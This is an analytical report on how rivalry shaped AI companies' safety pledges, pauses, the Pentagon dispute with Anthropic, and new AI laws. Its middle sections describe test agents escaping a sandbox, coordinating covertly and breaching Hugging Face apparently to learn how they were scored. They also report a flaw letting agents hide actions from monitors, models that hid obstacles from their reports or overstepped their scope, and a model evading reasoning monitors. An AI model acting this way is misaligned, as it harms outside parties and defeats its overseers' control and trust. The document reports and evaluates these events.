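OpenAI's reason for allowing itself to lower safeguards is that a careless rival raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Suppose a rival releases an unprotected model that helps novices make a pathogen as well as OpenAI's model could. Attackers will use the rival's model, so OpenAI's filter will stop few attacks while still refusing harmless questions from biologists. But this argument holds only if the two models are about equally capable. If OpenAI's is stronger, lowering its safeguards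 gives attackers help they couldn't get from the rival's model.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. One fear is that developers will weaken their safeguards in response to each other. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival limits this, but the least careful developer still determines the minimum. A company could protect its model much better than xAI protected Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI broke cheaply, and still leave it easy to attack.

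OpenAI does not appear to have announced an adjustment. But in ordinary reviews, its Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's carelessness can therefore help OpenAI justify a release without the public acknowledgement that the clause requires.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic called its policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

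The 2023 version of this pledge already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened this exception, in a footnote, to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of the company's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Stronger measures, including security that could keep state-backed hackers from stealing a model's weights, are now mostly recommendations.

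Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically accelerate AI research. If it has a significant lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. This resembles pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the second promise applies only if Anthropic has "strong evidence" about its competitors' safety, and competitors seldom publish enough to provide it.

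Anthropic's main argument is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

Whether a pause by one company would backfire depends on how much it reduces that company's chance of building a very powerful AI first. Suppose a careful and a careless company are equally likely to be first. The careful one would cause a disaster 10% of the time and the careless one 30%, so the overall risk is 20%. A pause reduces the careful company's risk to 2% but makes it less likely to be first. If its chance of being first falls to 40%, the overall risk drops to 18.8%. If it falls to 20%, the overall risk rises to 24.4%. The pause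 lowers the overall risk only if the careful company's chance of being first stays above about 36%.

These figures are invented, and they assume that the rival doesn't respond. In the Oxford model the rival does respond, and in Gan's it responds more weakly. Anthropic's argument depends on the safety research and political influence that a company might lose by falling behind, which neither model includes. A lone pause could therefore backfire, but Anthropic has not shown that it would.

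In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. It had found its capability thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high. It also said that governments had acted slowly and become more interested in competitiveness, and that it might be unable to meet the requirements for future models on its own. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

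Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives rivals less prominence in his personal account (Karnofsky 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). He says the revision was mainly about correcting design flaws. Declaring that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Two weeks before the rewrite, however, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like.

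Many readers felt that Anthropic had broken its word. One critic commented on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had made career decisions based on the pledge. A third complained that commenters were ignoring the financial interests of those defending the change. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also treated the change as a matter of trust.

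Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the policy to change a great deal and that he had discussed escape clauses in earlier writing. He also asked who, specifically, had promised what. The critics' evidence consists largely of remembered conversations, but he conceded that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for that. That concession supports the critics on what the company led people to expect, though it doesn't settle whether keeping the pledge would have been wise.

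Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to see it more favourably. They argue that Anthropic could have kept the pledge and actually paused, kept it and later used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last, partly because Anthropic now has to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. They worry that other companies will also drop their promises but publish nothing in return. They also say Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believes companies can't solve the problem separately.

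Anthropic had narrowed its rules before. On 14 May 2025 it changed its stricter security standard so that it no longer had to withstand attacks by sophisticated insiders, such as employees who might steal a model. Later that month it began applying the standard to its new models. Anthropic said the main danger came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, not from theft by a few employees. That argument is plausible and has nothing to do with rivals, but the company changed the rule just before it had to meet it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that month was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

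### Did GPT-5.3-Codex break OpenAI's rules?

In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed the release broke OpenAI's framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. The accusation has legal weight because a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January 2026.

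OpenAI answered that these safeguards are necessary only when high cyber ability comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It concluded from indirect tests and expert judgment that the model lacked this autonomy, but it admits it has no definitive test. It also called its framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, responded that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

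The framework gives each side some support. Its list of required safeguards includes protection against misalignment for any High cyber model that OpenAI uses internally on a large scale, with no mention of autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears only in the explanation of the risk. The plain reading favours the Midas Project, but OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, since a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to evade its controls. OpenAI's timing is harder to defend, because it published its interpretation along with the model, when the stricter reading would have required more safeguards.

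The evidence that competition caused this is circumstantial. Nolan describes the model as part of OpenAI's effort to regain its lead in AI coding. That effort gave the company a motive to choose the easier reading, but a motive doesn't show that competition was the reason. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

A similar dispute followed in July, after OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that an internally deployed model seemed to have reached the Critical cyber threshold, and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, agreed. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at that level.

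### Shorter tests and late system cards

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety tests from months to days. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with the reasoning model o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. The newspaper's unnamed sources blamed competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI.

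These reports appeared shortly before OpenAI's new framework, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to "keep up with this faster cadence", though it would still use experts for deeper checks. Automation makes sense for small updates to a model that testers already know well, but it is less adequate for a new model, because experts may need weeks to discover an ability that nobody thought to write a test for.

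OpenAI ended the same announcement by promising to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. The day before, it had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and it told reporters that the model was not a frontier model. In March 2025, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, describing the model as experimental. xAI released Grok 4, its strongest model at the time, in July 2025 and published the card in August.

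Model cards cost little compared with models, so saving money is unlikely to explain these gaps. But a company in a hurry can easily finish a model before its card, and none of these companies had to delay a launch until the card was ready. They also decided which releases counted as "frontier" or "experimental", which weakens a promise to report on every frontier model because a developer can change which models it covers by relabelling them.

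### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind made its promises depend on what its rivals did a year before Anthropic rewrote its policy. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company wrote that some safeguards would have much less value to society if other developers didn't use them too, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. This attracted far less criticism than Anthropic's change, perhaps because Google had only ever said it might put a model on hold.

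Meta published its Frontier AI Framework the same month and promised to stop developing any model that reached its Critical level. A model reaches that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a dangerous ability may no longer count once a rival's model offers it. In biology, OpenAI guards against this problem by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021 rather than with rivals' later releases.

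xAI's main problem has been lateness. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and said it would have a revised version within three months. It missed that date and published the new version in August.

### What the scorecards count

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the broadest review of company promises. Independent experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using published documents and the companies' survey answers, which the institute collected. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The best grade for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, was a D+, and six companies failed.

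The headline that no company scored above C+ depends on small margins. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported scores of 2.66 for Anthropic and 2.28 for OpenAI. On the institute's American grading scale, a B− starts at 2.7 and a C+ at 2.3, so Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04 points and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. Differences this small mean very little when the scores come from the judgments of a handful of experts.

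The index also doesn't measure whether companies keep their earlier promises. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth even though the reviewers named it, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as having weakened or eliminated commitments to pause development. That finding comes from the reviewers' reading of company policies and is separate from the grades. It is consistent with the text of Anthropic's and Google's policies, but the institute isn't neutral. It campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, and its president had publicly attacked OpenAI's adjustment clause.

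The Future of Life Institute also says that all four companies once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Defence contracts are lucrative, and xAI and Mistral were seeking them too. But governments were also urging companies to help with defence, so the reversals are weak evidence that competition alone was responsible.

Two other studies score companies against promises they made to governments. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, security and reporting, and 16 companies eventually signed them. "Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?" (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scores all 16 on what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. A zero means that the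 researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would score the same as one with none.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Anthropic's version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with the second promise. In "Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks" (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, which shows that the frameworks fall well short of those industries' standards but not that companies have weakened them.

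### How much of this is competition?

The policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all refer to rivals, so the link to competition is explicit in those cases. An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But a company's own explanation is imperfect evidence, because blaming rivals sounds better than admitting that keeping a promise would lose too much revenue. OpenAI's explanation of its shorter tests may instead understate the role of competition, since the company credited efficiency while people close to the testing blamed competition.

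Without rivals, OpenAI would have had no use for its adjustment clause. Anthropic would still have found its thresholds ambiguous, and its security standard might still have excluded insiders. But the requirements it called too hard to meet alone would have been easier to meet. Karnofsky wrote that meeting them might mean pausing development for years, and a company with no rivals could wait much longer. Those rules were therefore unworkable largely because pausing would have meant falling behind.

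Other changes look like ordinary learning. In 2024 Anthropic made one that it might well have made even without competitors. It extended the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. It had also finished one round of evaluations three days late.

Politics mattered too, though it is hard to separate from competition. Anthropic might have kept its pledge if a law had bound its rivals to the same rule, and its chief executive and the head of Google DeepMind have both suggested that one company can't slow down without regulation. But Karnofsky says that the poor prospects for regulation were already well known by February 2026 and did not prompt the rewrite. He also denies that the race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's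 pause as an opportunity, whatever anyone promised. Such companies would correspond to the most reckless player in Polborn's model.

The changes to safety frameworks follow a fairly consistent pattern. Anthropic kept the safeguards it was already running, as Williams and Freund point out, but dropped a promise that might one day have stopped it from building a stronger model. OpenAI kept its requirements for High models but allowed itself to relax them later. Models of the AI race would predict this, because keeping a filter that already works takes little effort, while pausing can make a company fall behind its competitors.

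Both companies paused some of their work in 2026 after incidents involving their agents, so a developer may stop even when its rules don't clearly require it. In version 3.1 of its policy, from April, Anthropic stated explicitly that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. But a rival deciding whether to slow down can't count on Anthropic to use that freedom.

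## When have developers held back a model or refused a customer?

In 2026, some companies that had loosened their promises also stopped training runs, withheld a model or lost a large customer rather than accept its terms. These decisions help test the claim that a company can't be careful while its rivals race.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, has agents develop ways to exploit software flaws. In its August investigation, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Fortune (2026) reported that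 the agents also hacked four other services.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. But OpenAI had already received warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May an internal team saw that an agent was using the message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

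That decision may have had nothing to do with competition, since an engineer at any company can misjudge an alert. But OpenAI began to hold back after an outside company had been harmed, although OpenAI's staff had seen part of the problem weeks earlier.

### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

| When in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | How long | What went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet | Limited code execution returned fairly quickly, and other work resumed case by case | Work that needed neither |
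| By mid-August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale training, evaluations and customer products |
| August | Its largest planned frontier training run | Until 28 August | Smaller-scale training |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Many tasks were still on hold on 18 August | Astra work that met the rules |
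| 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Tests in which agents attacked OpenAI's own defences |
| Late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI had also paused access to another model before this. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a model trained for long-running tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that the company's tests before deployment had not caught these failures.

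The August restrictions had two separate causes: the Hugging Face attack and a set of tests on Astra, a model that had taken no part in the attack. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It therefore paused any Astra work without the safeguards its framework requires at that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release.

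OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. It did report that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the model activity being monitored. Anthropic's newest customer filters add only about 1%. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's monitors examine whole sequences of an agent's actions, but it suggests that controlling agents takes much more computing than filtering a chatbot.

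OpenAI also changed what happens after an alert. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't. In June, staff could let the evaluation run while the evidence was unclear. Stopping is now the default, which matters most when a deadline is close.

It did not prevent another escape in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and OpenAI stopped training again. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression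 tool that many web programs use, so the repair also benefited people outside OpenAI.

Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, describes a pilot review earlier in the year in which the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then it had also informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. The pause therefore led to repairs, but the public has mainly OpenAI's word that they were sufficient.

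### Releasing Astra with limits

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown. It had not given a release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the slowdown delayed the model. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, paying customers got the model within days of the first organisations, but without its strongest cyber abilities. Those went to a small group of testers, and other defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

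The limits affect OpenAI's AI for defending computer systems, and Fortune reported that the company sees sales of such AI as a critical revenue stream. OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the new checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A false alarm could stop an agent that a customer has paid to run overnight, and the customer might not find out until morning.

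The same post gives evidence from OpenAI's own tests that the extra work improved the model. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets placed outside the assignment. Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and what replaced it

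Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to Astra, saying it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). An agent with both faults might change files without permission and not tell the user.

GPT-6.1 is the clearest case of a developer giving up a release because of how a model behaved. The August delay, by contrast, happened because the model was too capable for its safeguards. A filter that blocks hacking requests would not have solved GPT-6.1's problem, because the fault could appear in ordinary office work.

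OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, together with a lighter model called GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports, under "Blocker Deception", that both are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they met when they report on their work. One of the two kinds of fault that stopped GPT-6.1 is therefore also present, to some degree, in the model that replaced it. GPT-6.2 may still be more honest than GPT-6.1, but outsiders would need the same figures for GPT-6.1 to know what standard OpenAI applied.

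In early tests, both new models also resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI adjusted their refusals. The larger model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. This makes the favourable test results harder to trust.

OpenAI, however, became stricter on cybersecurity. In a test on recent flaws in Chrome and the engine that runs its web code, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI tightened the default limits in response and admitted that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. It charges developers 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra than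 for GPT-6 Astra.

### Anthropic's and Meta's delays

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. But on 14 August it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations. It had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. This pause was narrower than OpenAI's pauses because it did not cover all reinforcement learning.

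In September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He was also suggesting that the industry had no need to slow down together, so he had a reason to present Meta as already careful. Without test results or a planned release date, his statement is weak evidence of how much Meta gave up by delaying the model.

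### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic's dispute with the US military was about how customers may use a model. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

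In late February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until the afternoon of the 27th to drop the two limits. He threatened to exclude the company from the military's supply chain or to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. Dario Amodei refused. He argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since Hegseth was treating Claude as both dangerous and essential.

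President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally barred the company from Pentagon supply chains under two separate laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The ban went further than an ordinary lost contract because it could stop other defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

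Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the first, which was made under a law about the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the second law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", and the majority decided that it doesn't require hostile intent, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

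According to Steptoe, the government showed the appeals court that Claude had declined questions from one agency's researchers. It also cited Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would break the company's terms of use. The government argued that soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this concern reasonable. A customer can see a refusal as a malfunction even when it protects people under surveillance.

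The government's concern has some merit, because armed forces need to know in advance what their equipment will do. But the Pentagon could have addressed it by declining to buy Claude, and its supply chain risk label also applied to contractors' work. The evidence of a threat was also weaker than the label suggests. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and the government had abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after delivery. The court relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates.

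The case is still open. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

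### Does care pay?

Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). A high estimate helps the company's case in court, but the loss probably does exceed the $200 million contract, since contractors who also work for the Pentagon have a reason to avoid Claude.

The refusal also attracted users. TechCrunch reported estimates from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, that US downloads of Claude's app rose 37% on the day of the deadline and a further 51% the next day, roughly doubling daily downloads. Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. Many more people than usual deleted ChatGPT after OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

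The surge in downloads is good evidence that a public stand can win attention, but it is weak evidence that care generally helps a company's business. Downloads are free, and some people were probably curious about a company they had seen on the news. The surge also followed a dramatic refusal that everyone could understand. Less visible care, such as spending three more weeks checking a training environment, doesn't attract downloads.

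Surveys of business customers are better evidence of where the money comes from, though investors in the AI companies ran the two most useful ones. Menlo Ventures, which has a large stake in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical leaders for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Only 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and buyers switched more for better performance than for lower prices. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers for *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* and found that security and cost were becoming more important relative to accuracy.

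Both surveys predate the Pentagon dispute, but they suggest that a short delay does less commercial damage than companies fear. If 11% of customers switch in a year, about 1% do so in a month. A supplier that releases a month late would lose few existing customers, unless the delay itself makes more of them leave. It might lose more potential customers, who have no reason to wait.

The surveys also suggest that businesses pay for some kinds of care. Good security protects the buyer's data, and an agent that stays within its task saves the buyer trouble. OpenAI could therefore expect to gain customers by fixing GPT-6.1's faults. It had much less to gain from limiting Astra's hacking abilities, because the limit mostly protects people who are not its customers and frustrates the security firms that would pay for those abilities.

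Investors have not clearly punished companies for restraint. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times the value of the Pentagon contract, when it listed its shares on 19 November, and the shares rose 17% on the first day. OpenAI has pushed its listing back to next year. Bloomberg reported in late September that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and in November that it was raising money at $1.25 trillion. That fall might reflect the incidents, the delays, Anthropic's success or general doubts about AI spending, so we can't tell from it how much, if at all, the pauses lowered the valuation.

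### What made companies stop, and did rivals follow?

Nearly every technical pause with a known cause followed an incident or a bad test result. A lead over rivals may have made stopping easier, but OpenAI did not cite one when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale, so the company gave up an update but not its place in the market. The decision would have been harder if the shelved model had been its answer to a stronger rival.

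Legal exposure is another plausible motive. After the Midas Project's complaint under California's SB 53, developing Astra without the safeguards for the Critical level would have invited a stronger complaint. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, so another break-in would have cost them more. Neither company cited these motives, and they would have gained little by doing so.

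Developers paused despite competition, but competition may have kept the pauses short. Most lasted days or weeks, whereas Holden Karnofsky feared that Anthropic's old pledge might require it to stop for years. The 2026 record therefore gives little evidence about whether a company would accept a delay long enough to lose its competitive position.

There is little sign that rivals slowed down in response. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 two days before GPT-6 Astra came out, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI stopped training. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 two days before Anthropic's listing and said it beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. By then the heads of both companies had called for the industry to pace itself, but each company had paused after problems of its own.

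The Pentagon found a replacement for Claude even faster, as OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, though it had accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's refusal may have helped OpenAI win those assurances, but the military still bought a frontier model on the terms it wanted.

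## What do laws now require, and do governments race too?

Companies that loosened their safety promises often pointed to rivals that had promised less. A law can remove that reason by requiring every company to take the same precautions.

Suppose two companies compete for sales worth €100 million. If both test their models thoroughly, or both skip the tests, they split the sales evenly. If only one skips them, it launches first and takes €70 million. Testing costs €5 million. Each company that skips the tests also costs both companies €10 million on average, because an accident would damage the whole industry. One company's earnings, in millions of euros, are then:

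| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 45 | 15 |
| Company skips the tests | 60 | 30 |

Skipping tests earns a company €15 million more whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore skip them and earn €30 million each, although each would earn €45 million if both tested. A fine changes this if its expected cost to a company is more than €15 million. If the regulator catches one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed €150 million. Both companies earn more under such a law, so a company can sincerely ask for a rule that it wouldn't follow voluntarily.

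### When a binding rule fails

The rule works much less well if one of the companies is abroad, where the law doesn't apply. That company skips the tests and earns 60, while the one that obeys earns 15, half of what it would earn with no law. The danger still falls, because only one company is now careless. But the government has hurt its own company and helped a foreign one, which gives it a reason not to pass the law.

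Governments can partly avoid this by regulating what companies sell in their territory, wherever the companies are based, as the EU does. Chinese companies were among those that received the EU's first information requests, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). This approach works less well for a model whose weights anyone can download, and a company with no sales or staff in Europe has little to fear from a European fine.

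A rule also fails if nobody enforces it, as New York City's bias-audit law showed. It can fail even when companies fully obey it, if the duty is mostly paperwork. For example, a law may require a developer to publish a safety plan and follow it without saying how strict the plan must be, so competition affects what goes into it. A developer that promises to stop work at a certain level of danger breaks the law if it carries on, but one that promises only to "consider" the danger does not, so the law can encourage companies to promise less. It still has some use, because outsiders can compare the plans and a company can't safely lie about its own.

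### The main laws

| Law | Principle and duty | Who is covered | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Transparency: document the model, inform businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content | Companies that offer such models in the EU | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
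| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Robustness and safety: test the model, including by attacking it, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | Companies that offer the most advanced models in the EU | The same dates | The same |
| EU AI Act, chatbots and generated content | Transparency: tell people that they are dealing with AI, and mark or label AI-made content | Companies that make or use such systems | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marking content from older systems | The same |
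| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Fairness, human oversight and robustness: control risks, check data for bias, let people intervene and meet accuracy standards | Makers and users of AI for decisions such as hiring and credit, and of AI in regulated products | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 in regulated products | The same |
| California, SB 53 | Transparency and accountability: publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
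| New York, RAISE Act | Transparency and accountability: publish a safety plan and follow it, and report incidents within 72 hours | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual outside audits, starting in 2028, of whether frontier developers followed their own plans. Neither California nor New York requires such audits.

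The EU's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must then address risks including chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

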